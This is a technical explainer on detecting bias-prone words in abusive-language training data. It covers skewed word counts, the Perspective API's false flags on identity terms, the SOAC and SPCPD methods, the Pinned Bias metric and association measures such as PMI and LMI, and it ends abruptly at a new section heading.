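# Finding bias-prone words in abusive-language training data from skewed word distributions

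## What are bias-prone words, and how does training data produce them?

An abusive-language classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be abusive. News sites, social networks and researchers use these programs to screen more comments than any staff could read. To build one, developers collect posts, have people label each one as abusive or not, and run a learning algorithm that finds which features of the text go with which label. The labels go by several names, including "hate speech", which usually means attacks on people for belonging to a group, and "toxic" and "offensive", which also cover general rudeness.

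A bias-prone word is one that, without good reason, makes a classifier more likely to label a text abusive. Many known examples are identity terms, words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". Others are ordinary words. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) describes a classifier that rated "my house is dirty" as hateful with a probability of 0.86, and "i gotta go" with a probability of 0.71. Both "dirty" and "gotta" were frequent in the training posts labelled hateful.

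That suggests finding such words by counting how often each word occurs in abusive and in harmless posts, and looking for words that are much more common in one group. But the counts alone can't distinguish bias-prone words like "gotta" from insults like "idiot", which also occur mostly in abusive posts. People use "idiot" to abuse each other, so a classifier that ignored it would detect abuse less well.

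### How a word gets its weight

One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression on single words, ignores word order and represents a post as a list of the words in it. Each word in the vocabulary has a numerical weight. To score a post, the program adds the weights of the words present and a constant, then converts the sum into a probability.

During training, the algorithm scores a labelled post, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. An abusive post therefore raises the weight of every word in it, including "the" and "football", while a harmless post lowers the weight of every word it contains. Over many passes, the weight of "the" ends up near zero because the word is about as common in abusive posts as in harmless ones. A word that appears mainly in abusive posts ends up with a positive weight, whatever it means.

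Four counts describe the position of any one word in a labelled dataset:

| | Abusive | Not abusive | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word present | a | b | a + b |
| Word absent | c | d | c + d |
| All posts | a + c | b + d | N |

The word's document frequency is a + b, the number of posts that contain it at least once. Within the two classes its document frequencies are a and b. The base rate is the share of all posts that are abusive, (a + c)/N. A word is skewed when the abusive share of its own posts, a/(a + b), departs from the base rate, and the plainest way to express this is a ratio:

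skew ratio = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [(a + c)/N]

A value of 1 means that the word is as common in abuse as elsewhere. The value also equals the word's frequency among abusive posts, a/(a + c), divided by its frequency among all posts, (a + b)/N, which is useful because some papers publish only those two frequencies.

If the word were the only feature in a logistic regression, training would give it a weight of ln(ad/bc), the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of abuse with the word and the odds without it. A real model fits weights for thousands of words together. If "football" occurs in abusive posts only beside a strong slur, the slur may get most of the weight, leaving "football" with little effect on the prediction. Skew in the dataset therefore makes a word likely, but not certain, to be bias-prone in the classifier.

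Neural networks have no single weight per word and can, in principle, take context into account. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, still found the problem in such networks. They attribute it to too little data, which leaves the model with "no error signal" that would force it to make finer distinctions. If most training comments with a given word are toxic, a model that predicts the label from that word alone will make few errors on those comments.

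A classifier's overall false positive rate is the share of the b + d harmless posts, those in the "not abusive" column of the table, that it flags as abusive. The false positive rate for a word is the share it flags of the b harmless posts that contain that word. If the word's rate is well above the overall rate, the word is probably bias-prone. Researchers normally measure both rates on posts kept out of training.

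### The word "gay" in Wikipedia comments

The best-known figures on skew come from Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, a skew ratio of 6.

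They published percentages, not counts, but the count table is easy to approximate. In a test set drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same base rate, the table for "gay" looked roughly like this:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 370 | 270 | 640 |
| Does not | 11,900 | 115,280 | 127,180 |
| All comments | 12,270 | 115,550 | 127,820 |

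About 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, though the published 3% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from just under half to two thirds. If the word were the only feature in a logistic regression, it would get a weight of about 2.6, and its presence would raise the estimated probability of toxicity from 9% to 58%.

Other identity terms were far less skewed, and a few leaned the other way. The ratios below follow from the frequencies that Dixon and colleagues give:

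| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Skew ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

Of the thirteen terms with published frequencies, nine were more common in toxic comments than overall, so naming a group is evidently not enough to make a word skewed. The figures for rare words are also somewhat suspect. 0.01% of some 12,000 toxic comments is about one comment, so the low ratio for "bisexual" is almost no evidence.

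Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for software developers, describes how the people who built the classifier missed this problem. Worried about errors in the training data, they audited the raters' labels for accuracy, but users still ran into false positives. A second audit found that most comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. In the Wikipedia comments, that is true of "gay" but not of "muslim", where about a fifth of the comments are labeled toxic, or "black", where about a ninth are. Google's training data may have been broader than the Wikipedia set. Checking labels one at a time cannot reveal this fault, because every label can be right while the collection still links a harmless word to abuse.

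Toxic comments also tend to be shorter than others, and the toxic share of comments containing a given term changes with their length. Dixon and colleagues therefore worked within length brackets when they tried to correct the imbalance by adding neutral text. Vasserman reports in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides from Jigsaw, that the bias was worse for short comments. A likely reason is that a short comment has few other words to lower the score. In one example from the slides, a classifier trained without any correction gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82.

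### Why the datasets are skewed

Abuse is rare in an ordinary sample of posts. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimated that it makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had annotators read 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every language and country. At 0.7%, a team that wants 5,000 hateful examples has to label more than 700,000 tweets, usually several times each.

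Few teams can afford that, so most search for abuse instead. Founta and colleagues took most of their 80,000 tweets at random, but for one eighth of the set they chose tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from a dictionary of offensive terms. They note that pre-selecting tweets with known hate words biases the dataset. Other teams relied on such words much more heavily. A widely used set by Thomas Davidson and colleagues consists of about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Annotators labeled 77% of them offensive and another 6% hateful. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy gathered tweets using hate-related terms and users, and nearly a third of the tweets in their set are racist or sexist.

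A search of this kind raises the base rate, as intended, but it also brings in words that often appear alongside the search term. Suppose a team searches for an anti-Muslim slur. The words "Muslim" and "mosque" enter the dataset in posts that contain the slur, and annotators mark most of those posts as abusive. Posts about a mosque's opening hours don't match the query, so b in the count table is much too small compared with the platform as a whole, and "mosque" looks more abusive than it is. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) treat such collection shortcuts as a separate kind of bias because they can accidentally tie features of the language to the toxic label.

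Random sampling would not remove all of the skew, because abusers target some groups much more than others. In the Indian tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled, 41% of the hate was religious, most of it against Muslims. In the German tweets, up to 66% of the hate was political. "Muslim" might therefore still be a skewed word in a representative sample of Indian tweets. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) also lists the labellers' prejudices as a possible cause, along with the make-up of the online population and the way researchers select items to label.

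Some skew is accidental. In the Twitter data that Badjatiya and colleagues used, one account's handle appeared in 17 tweets, 13 of them hateful, and the classifier gave a harmless tweet that mentioned the account a 0.80 probability of being hateful. It also rated "kat is a woman" at 0.63 and "alice is a woman" at 0.23, though nobody would have thought to put "kat" on a list of sensitive words.

### The Perspective API

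The Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017, has the fullest public record of such errors. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. The service still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

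Within months of the launch, Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" ranked among the least toxic phrases. That September, Fortune (2017) carried an explanation based on the training data, where such words often appeared in comments with swearing or other offensive language. On August 15, 2018, Badjatiya and colleagues recorded scores of 0.87 for "that arab killed the plants" and 0.74 for "can you throw that garbage please". They also tried "People will die if they kill Obamacare", which scored 0.78, down from 95% in Engadget's test the year before.

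AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* compared 198 phrases in three languages. A polite sentence mentioning that the writer is a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French, and AlgorithmWatch suspected that differences in training data caused the gap. That is plausible, but Perspective tends to rate German text as more toxic in general, so the word itself may explain only part of the gap. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot trace their cause, because Jigsaw never fully documented the data and the annotation. Applying the word-count explanation to the live service is therefore an inference from the Wikipedia comments, though a good one.

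The effect of a false flag depends on how a site uses the score. If it removes everything above a threshold, people find it harder to discuss gay life there. If it only uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, Dixon and colleagues observe, comments with "gay" in them might even appear sooner than others. In practice, false flags seem to mostly harm the groups that the classifiers should protect. Hartmann and colleagues list LGBTQIA+ content, slurs that their targets have reclaimed, and African-American English among the speech that Perspective flags too often. Developers have also used Perspective to filter the training text for large language models, which removes some of the same speech from that text. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services and found that they were more likely to suppress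 speech related to identity than other speech.

The rarity of abuse makes this problem worse. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy, or 290 in every 100,000. In a sample of that size, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would also flag about 1,000 harmless tweets, and more wherever a bias-prone word is common. When Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, they traced the false alarms mainly to profane or aggressive language aimed at no protected group, rather than to identity terms.

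## How does counting words across classes pick out bias-prone words?

Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of 51 identity terms by hand, so it could only contain words that someone already suspected. Badjatiya and colleagues proposed two methods that search the whole vocabulary instead. Skewed Occurrence Across Classes (SOAC) counts words in the training data. Skewed Predicted Class Probability Distribution (SPCPD) feeds words one at a time to the trained classifier. They tested both methods on Wikipedia comments and on tweets.

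### Skewed Occurrence Across Classes

SOAC begins by reducing the labels to two. Hateful and offensive posts form a single class, and neutral posts form the other. As in the count table earlier, let a be the number of abusive posts that contain a word and b the number of harmless posts that contain it. The method then has three steps:

1. Drop every word whose frequency is below a cutoff.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those that occur in more abusive posts than neutral ones, so that a > b.
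3. Sort what is left by document frequency, a + b, with the largest first. Where two words tie, put the one with the higher abusive share, a/(a + b), first.

The cutoff is needed because small counts are unreliable. A word that occurs only once, in an abusive post, has an abusive share of 100%, and any large collection of posts contains many such words, often typos and names. But the cutoff also removes rare words that a classifier may have learned. Any cutoff above 17, for example, would remove the account handle that appeared in 17 tweets.

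The second step removes words that occur mostly in harmless posts, even though such words can be heavily skewed toward abusive ones. "Homosexual" was four times as common in toxic Wikipedia comments as in all comments. Based on the frequencies Dixon and colleagues published, it appeared in about 100 toxic comments and 160 others, so SOAC would drop it.

The sort has the largest effect on what a reader of the list sees. SOAC sorts words by document frequency and uses the abusive share only to break ties. Document frequencies run into the thousands, and two words near the top of the list will rarely have exactly the same one, so the abusive share hardly affects the order. Apart from breaking ties, skew matters only for getting onto the list. Suppose "you" occurs in 5,000 posts, 55% of them abusive, and "mosque" occurs in 400 posts, 99% of them abusive. SOAC puts "you" far above "mosque".

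If a classifier is wrong about a common word, it will make more mistakes than if it is equally wrong about a rare one. But training usually leaves very common words, like "the", with weights close to zero, so the top twenty words on a SOAC list may be the ones that affect the classifier least.

### Scoring words one at a time

SPCPD needs no counts. It treats a single word as if it were a whole post and records what the classifier makes of it:

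SPCPD(w) = the largest value of p(c | w) over all classes c except "neutral"

Here p(c | w) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c when the text is only the word w. A word goes on the list if its score is at least τ, a threshold the user chooses. For a two-class classifier, the score is the probability of "abusive".

With more classes, taking the maximum can hide a word's association with abuse. If a classifier gives a word a probability of 0.4 for "hateful", 0.4 for "offensive" and 0.2 for "neutral", the word's SPCPD score is 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the word, although its combined probability for the two abusive classes is 0.8, four times its probability for "neutral".

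The method's main advantage is that it requires only sending text to a classifier and reading the scores. Someone outside the company that built the classifier can submit every word in a dictionary and keep the ones that score highly. Badjatiya and colleagues did this with Jigsaw's Perspective API, where outsiders could not count the words in the training data. Jigsaw is about to close that service, but the method works on any classifier that returns probabilities.

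SPCPD also measures the problem more directly. In a logistic regression with one word as its only feature, the one-word probability is exactly the word's abusive share, a/(a + b), so a threshold of 0.5 would select the same words as SOAC's second step, except for exact ties. Real classifiers learn from thousands of words together, and the two methods then give different results. In the earlier example of "football" and the slur, SOAC may list "football", while SPCPD can show that the classifier associates abuse with the slur instead.

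One-word scores seem to reflect skew in the training data. *Competency Problems* (2021) describes a similar test on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the three answers, the researchers chose the 50 words most strongly linked to it statistically in the training data and the 50 most weakly linked. They then gave the model each word on its own. On SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs, the average probability of the answer was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words than for the weakly linked ones. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points.

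The same paper warns that such inputs are very unnatural and may not fully reflect how a model treats the words in context. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) give good reason to take this seriously in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left. One model, asked for the color of a flower in a picture, answered yellow with a confidence of 0.83. When the question was cut to "flower?", it still answered yellow, with a confidence of 0.82.

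People could not make sense of most of these fragments. On questions about a passage of text, their accuracy score fell from 81 to 32 when they saw the shortened version. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' confidence to a general tendency of neural networks to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. A one-word post is such an input for most abusive-language classifiers. Some high SPCPD scores may therefore not reflect how the classifier treats the word in ordinary sentences, and a low score doesn't guarantee that a word is harmless in a sentence.

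Placing the word in sentences avoids part of this problem. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) uses 33 template sentences that range from harmless to very toxic. The test replaces the word "person" in each template with the word of interest and records how much the toxicity score changes. An inoffensive word should barely change any of the 33 scores, while a highly offensive one should raise them all. This takes 33 requests per word instead of one, and someone has to write the templates, but unlike a single probability, it shows where on the range from harmless to toxic the word affects the score.

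### The words that the methods found

The top words on the two automatic lists have little in common with Dixon and colleagues' hand-made list, which consists almost entirely of identity terms such as "gay", "lesbian", "transgender", "muslim", "black" and "white". Hardly any of the top words on the automatic lists are identity terms. Those lists include insults such as "nerd" and "donkey", function words (which carry grammar more than meaning), and informal spellings such as "yall" and "gotta".

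Some automatic finds, such as "gotta", are valuable because a classifier has no good reason to treat them as abuse and no list of social groups would contain them. The informal spellings may also matter more than they seem to, because classifiers trained on such data flag tweets in African-American English more often, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). People who write "nerd" in an argument on Wikipedia are usually insulting someone, so the classifier is probably right to count it as some evidence of abuse. "Donkey" can be an insult or refer to the animal. Neither method separates these cases, since both select words only by how strongly they are linked to the abusive label.

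The absence of identity terms is surprising because these words first drew attention to the problem. For the Wikipedia comments, SOAC's second step explains much of it. The table applies this step to some of the terms on the hand-made list. The counts, like those for "gay" earlier, are estimates from Dixon and colleagues' rounded percentages.

| Term | Toxic comments (a) | Other comments (b) | Toxic share | Is a > b? |
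|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 370 | 270 | 58% | yes |
| queer | 37 | 40 | 48% | no, but within rounding |
| homosexual | 98 | 157 | 38% | no |
| lesbian | 12 | 39 | 24% | no |
| muslim | 25 | 103 | 19% | no |
| white | 110 | 784 | 12% | no |
| black | 86 | 681 | 11% | no |

All seven words are more common in toxic comments than in comments generally, but only "gay" clearly passes.

An automatic list can do better on identity terms. *Power of Explanations* (2022) describes one built by estimating how much each word contributes to a classifier's decisions. It recovered 12 of the 25 words on a manual list, including "muslim", "black" and "gay", but missed "homosexual" and "transgender". It also included "nazi" and "fucking", which did not surprise the researchers, who named their tool a "misuse detector" rather than a bias detector. They reason that a classifier can be oversensitive even to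 a word that is real evidence of hate, and might then block, for example, a discussion of history.

Identity terms also remain a problem in much newer systems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services rely disproportionately on these terms, so they often flag harmless posts. The services also have trouble with hateful posts that refer to a group by an unfamiliar name. A search for bias-prone words that finds "yall" but not "muslim" has therefore missed an important word, even if the search was done correctly.

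### What happens when most posts are abusive

SOAC requires a word to occur in more abusive posts than neutral ones, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 50%. Whether that is high or low depends on the proportion of abusive posts in the dataset, which differs greatly between the two datasets.

The tweets are the lexicon-based set mentioned earlier. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected them for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* from the timelines of 33,458 Twitter users who had used terms from the website Hatebase. At least three people labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and each tweet got the label chosen by the majority.

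*HateCheck* (2020) reports that the version the researchers released has 24,783 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful, 19,190 are offensive and 4,163 are neither. Badjatiya and colleagues merged the hateful and offensive tweets into one class of 20,620, or 83.2% of the dataset.

That changes what SOAC's rule means. A word with no connection to abuse at all would occur in abusive tweets 83% of the time, simply because 83% of the tweets are abusive. It would easily pass a threshold of 50%. The skew ratio introduced earlier, which divides a word's abusive share by the base rate, shows how much the rule varies between datasets:

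| Dataset | Base rate | Skew ratio needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 9.6% | above 5.2 |
| Tweets, hateful and offensive merged | 83.2% | above 0.6 |
| Tweets, only hateful counted as abusive | 5.8% | above 8.7 |

The rule is far too lenient for the merged tweets, where a word can be almost five times as frequent in the harmless tweets as in the abusive ones and still count as skewed towards abuse. In the Wikipedia comments, a word has to be more than nine times as frequent in toxic comments as in the others, which is too strict for most identity terms.

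The last row describes the same tweets with the classes merged differently. *HateCheck* counts offensive tweets as non-hateful, which lowers the base rate to 5.8%. A word would now need a ratio fourteen times as high to get onto the list, even though people use the words in the same way.

The rule removes very few words when the tweets are merged the way Badjatiya and colleagues merged them. It would probably drop "charlie" and "bird". Both are in the Hatebase lexicon, but Davidson and colleagues found that people generally don't use them in a hateful way, and that the tweets their classifier rated most harmless contained such terms. Almost any ordinary word would pass, and sorting by document frequency would then put the most common ones at the top. This is probably why function words and informal spellings rank so high. Most identity terms would pass too, but they would be far down the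 list because they are much rarer than words like "yall". "Gotta" may be bias-prone, but its place on a SOAC list from this dataset isn't evidence that it is.

The account handle from the previous section has the same problem. Its 13 hateful tweets out of 17 come to 76%, which is below the base rate, although Badjatiya and colleagues present it as an example of a classifier learning a stereotype. A random draw of 17 tweets from the merged dataset would contain about 14 hateful ones on average, and 13 or fewer about a third of the time. The counts therefore show no association between the handle and hate, or a very slightly negative one.

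The classifier gave a harmless tweet that mentioned the account a score of 0.80, which is also close to the base rate. It wasn't returning the base rate for everything, though, since it gave "alice is a woman" 0.23. Something in the tweet raised the score, possibly the handle, but the counts don't explain why. A neural network can give weight to a rare token for reasons that have little to do with its overall share of abusive posts, such as the other words in those 17 tweets.

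Merging the labels also undid the main purpose of the dataset. Davidson and colleagues labelled offensive language and hate speech separately because earlier work had confused them, which meant that "we erroneously consider many people to be hate speakers". Many of the tweets they labelled offensive contained curse words, everyday slang or quotations from rap lyrics. Researchers still combine the two classes. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) describes doing so for its two-class experiments, and running SOAC on that version of the data would produce the same kind of list.

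The obvious fix is to compare a word's abusive share with the base rate instead of with 50%. In the merged tweets, a word would then need a share above 83% to qualify as bias-prone, so the handle would not qualify. In the Wikipedia comments, all seven identity terms in the table would. But this rule would admit any word even slightly above the base rate, and many words will be there by chance. A usable rule also has to consider the size of the difference and the number of posts behind it, which is what measures such as PMI and significance tests are for.

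### Pinned Bias

To compare classifiers and lists, Badjatiya and colleagues introduced a metric called Pinned Bias. It uses the same one-word probability as SPCPD. For a list T of words,

PB(T) = the average over all words w in T of |p(hateful | w) − φ|

where φ, the "pin", is the probability that the word is supposed to have. The three variants differ only in the pin:

- In the mean variant, φ is the average one-word probability of all the words on the list. The score is high if the classifier treats the listed words very differently from each other.
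- In the symmetric variant, φ is 0.5 for every word, and any departure from it counts as bias.
- In the asymmetric variant, φ is 0.5 for words that score above 0.5. For the others φ is the word's own probability, so they add nothing. Only leaning towards "hateful" counts.

A list of two words is enough to see how differently they behave:

| One-word probabilities | Mean | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
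|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the two words are "gay" and "muslim", the bottom row is the best outcome, but the symmetric variant scores it as badly as the top row. The mean variant gives a perfect score to a classifier that labels both words hateful. Only the asymmetric variant orders the three cases sensibly, so it is the most useful variant for finding false alarms.

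Pinned Bias is easier to compute than pinned AUC, the metric Dixon and colleagues used. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen abusive comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dixon and colleagues calculated a term's pinned AUC by measuring AUC on a mixture of comments containing the term and an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. If the classifier scores harmless comments with that term too highly, they outrank abusive comments from the rest of the mixture, and the pinned AUC falls.

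Pinned AUC only works well if the terms have similar proportions of abusive comments in the test set. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) compares two versions of the Perspective classifier. The early version had known bias around words such as "gay" and "transgender", which Jigsaw had tried to correct in the later one. When the researchers deliberately skewed the proportions in the test set, pinned AUC obscured the known bias. Pinned Bias avoids this problem because it needs no test comments. Garg and colleagues suggest using it alongside pinned AUC or instead of it.

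They also point out the metric's main limitation, that it uses the same pin for every word although the right value varies. A probability of 0.9 is reasonable for a slur but much too high for "woman". Because the metric doesn't account for this difference, a classifier that correctly recognizes slurs gets a worse score if the word list contains them.

Pinned Bias could also be misleading because it is measured on one-word inputs. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be as unsure as possible about texts cut down to a few words, and accuracy on normal texts stayed about the same. They didn't work on abuse detection, but the same training could push a two-class classifier's one-word probabilities towards 0.5. All three variants of Pinned Bias would then be close to zero, even if the classifier still flagged "I am a gay man" as abusive.

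### Do the automatic lists find more bias?

On the Wikipedia comments, before any attempt to remove the bias, the asymmetric variant was 0.0144 for the hand-made list, 0.0666 for the SOAC list and 0.0505 for the SPCPD list. By this measure, the classifier leaned towards "hateful" three to five times as strongly on the words from the two automatic lists. This does not show that the automatic methods are better, because, as Badjatiya and colleagues rightly say, scores for different detection strategies are not comparable.

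The comparison is circular for SPCPD. It selects words to which the classifier gives a high probability when they stand alone, and Pinned Bias measures that same probability. A list chosen this way should beat one that people chose for social reasons, even if it contained only classifier quirks. SOAC has a milder version of this advantage because it selects words that appear mostly in abusive examples in the classifier's training data.

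SPCPD's lead is surprisingly small. If all its words had scored at least 0.5, the symmetric and asymmetric variants would be equal, but on the Wikipedia comments they were 0.2101 and 0.0505. The difference, about 0.16, is the average amount by which words on the list fell short of 0.5. No word can fall short by more than 0.5, so at least about 32% of them must have scored below it. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have labeled those words harmless. Either the threshold was well under 0.5, or the classifier that produced these scores was not the one that had selected the words.

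On the tweets, the SOAC words had a Pinned Bias of 0.4370 and the SPCPD words only 0.2553, which is also odd because SPCPD picks the highest-scoring words. This might be because the SPCPD list was longer and reached further down the ranking. The base rate also makes both numbers hard to interpret. If a classifier ignored its input and gave every word a probability of 0.83, the symmetric and asymmetric variants of Pinned Bias would both be 0.33, which is higher than the SPCPD words' score.

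The hand-made list could still contain bias-prone words despite its low score, because the score is an average and most identity terms were never strongly skewed in the Wikipedia comments. If the list had all 51 of Dixon and colleagues' terms, a score of 0.0144 could come from two words with probabilities of about 0.87 and 49 words below 0.5. Those two words might cause many false alarms. Deleting the other 49 from the list would raise its Pinned Bias to 0.37 without changing the classifier.

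A more informative comparison would measure the false positive rate for each listed word on harmless posts from outside the classifier's training data. This would take more work because every word needs labelled posts, but it would count "nerd" as a problem only when the classifier flags harmless uses of it. A list scores better on Pinned Bias for any word that the classifier rates as hateful, whether or not that rating is justified, so a list made up entirely of slurs would probably score best.

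## Which statistic should rank the skewed words?

SOAC ranks the words on its list almost entirely by document frequency. Several other statistics could replace document frequency, and they differ most in how they treat very rare and very common words.

The table compares the statistics on four words from an invented dataset of 10,000 posts. Of these, 1,000 are abusive, so the base rate is 10%. No word occurs more than once in a post.

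| Word | Posts | Abusive posts | PMI | Local mutual information | z | On the SOAC list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 200 | 150 | 2.91 | 0.044 | 30.6 | yes |
| muslim | 120 | 72 | 2.58 | 0.019 | 18.3 | yes |
| you | 4,000 | 600 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 10.5 | no |
| a username | 4 | 4 | 3.32 | 0.001 | 6.0 (unreliable) | no |

With a cutoff of 10, SOAC drops the username because it is too rare, and "you" because most posts containing it are harmless.

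### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, abusive) = log₂ [p(w, abusive) ÷ (p(w) × p(abusive))]

Here p(w, abusive) is the share of all posts that are abusive and contain the word, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(abusive) is the base rate. The expression in square brackets is the skew ratio from the first section, so PMI is its logarithm. A word unrelated to abuse has a PMI of 0, and each doubling of the skew ratio adds 1. "Idiot" is 7.5 times as common in abusive posts as in all posts, so its PMI is log₂ 7.5, or 2.91.

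*Word Association Norms Mutual Information and Lexicography* proposed the measure for word pairs, under the name "association ratio", as a more objective alternative to asking thousands of people what word a prompt such as "doctor" brings to mind.

The base rate is the same for every word, so ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by abusive share. The number of posts a word appears in doesn't affect its rank. In the example, the username comes first, with the highest PMI possible at a base rate of 10%. "You" comes last, because a word that occurs in 40% of all posts can't be very skewed when only 10% of posts are abusive.

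The highest possible PMI is log₂(1 ÷ base rate). It is 3.4 for the Wikipedia comments but less than 0.3 for the Twitter data when hateful and offensive tweets form a single class. A PMI cutoff that works on one dataset can therefore be meaningless on another.

Researchers usually deal with rare words as SOAC does, by setting a minimum count. *Using Fisher’s Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) considers only word sequences that occur at least three times. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022), which studies programs that judge whether two questions mean the same thing, calls a word biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its uses belong to one class. The merged tweets have a base rate of 83%, so most of the common words in them would meet the 80% threshold.

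A minimum count also tends to shift the problem to words just above the cutoff. *Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a study of how political parties use words differently, gives the example of a published list of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents. The list required at least 10 uses of a name, and its top entries included Lucienne, Glynnis and Dov. Monroe and colleagues suspect that most of the top names had barely more than 10 uses. With a cutoff of 100, the list would probably fill up with names used slightly more than 100 times.

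Normalized PMI, one of the formulas collected by the German language research institute IDS Mannheim, corrects for rarity more gradually. It divides PMI by −log₂ p(w, abusive), which is larger for rarer combinations. In the example, "idiot" gets 0.48, "muslim" 0.36, the username 0.29 and "you" 0.14. The username falls from first place to third, which still seems too high for evidence from four posts.

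### Local mutual information

Local mutual information, or LMI, gives much more weight to frequency. It multiplies PMI by the share of posts in which the word and the class occur together:

LMI(w, abusive) = p(w, abusive) × PMI(w, abusive)

For "idiot" this is 0.015 × 2.91, or 0.044. The username drops to last place because it occurs in only four abusive posts. But "you" now ranks above "muslim" because it occurs in more than eight times as many abusive posts, even though its PMI is less than a quarter as high.

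On real data, this preference for common words can dominate the ranking. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) ranked two-word phrases in SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset mentioned earlier. Its three labels are about equally common, so a phrase unrelated to the labels would have the label "contradiction" about a third of the time. "In the" had the highest LMI for that label, although it occurred with it only 42% of the time. "Nobody is" occurred with it every time but ranked sixth because it was much rarer.

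Román Jaimes proposed replacing the first factor with the logarithm of the number of times the phrase and label occur together. The first factor for a phrase that occurs 1,000 times with the label is then 1.5 times that of a phrase that occurs 100 times, instead of 10 times. In the new ranking, "nobody is" came first, and every phrase in the top 15 had the label "contradiction" at least 83% of the time. Five of the 15 were negations, compared with one under ordinary LMI. In the invented example, the new version orders the words "idiot", "muslim", username, "you". A word that occurs in only one abusive post gets a score of zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

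Román Jaimes made the change for data in which crowd workers wrote the sentences, often by adding a negation, and did not test it on abusive language. The change also assumes that phrases like "in the" are noise. *Competency Problems*, which analyzes the same dataset, comes closer to the opposite view. It finds that many of the words with the strongest statistical evidence of skew, including "for", "to" and "near", are very frequent and only slightly skewed, and it argues that such words also affect a model's predictions.

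The paper's test of the model only partly supports this. It averaged the effect over groups of 50 words, so it can't separate the effect of "for" from that of "nobody". The question matters for abuse detection because a word like "you" that slightly raised a post's abuse score would affect a large share of posts, although it would seldom be enough to flag a harmless one.

### Two hate-speech datasets ranked by LMI

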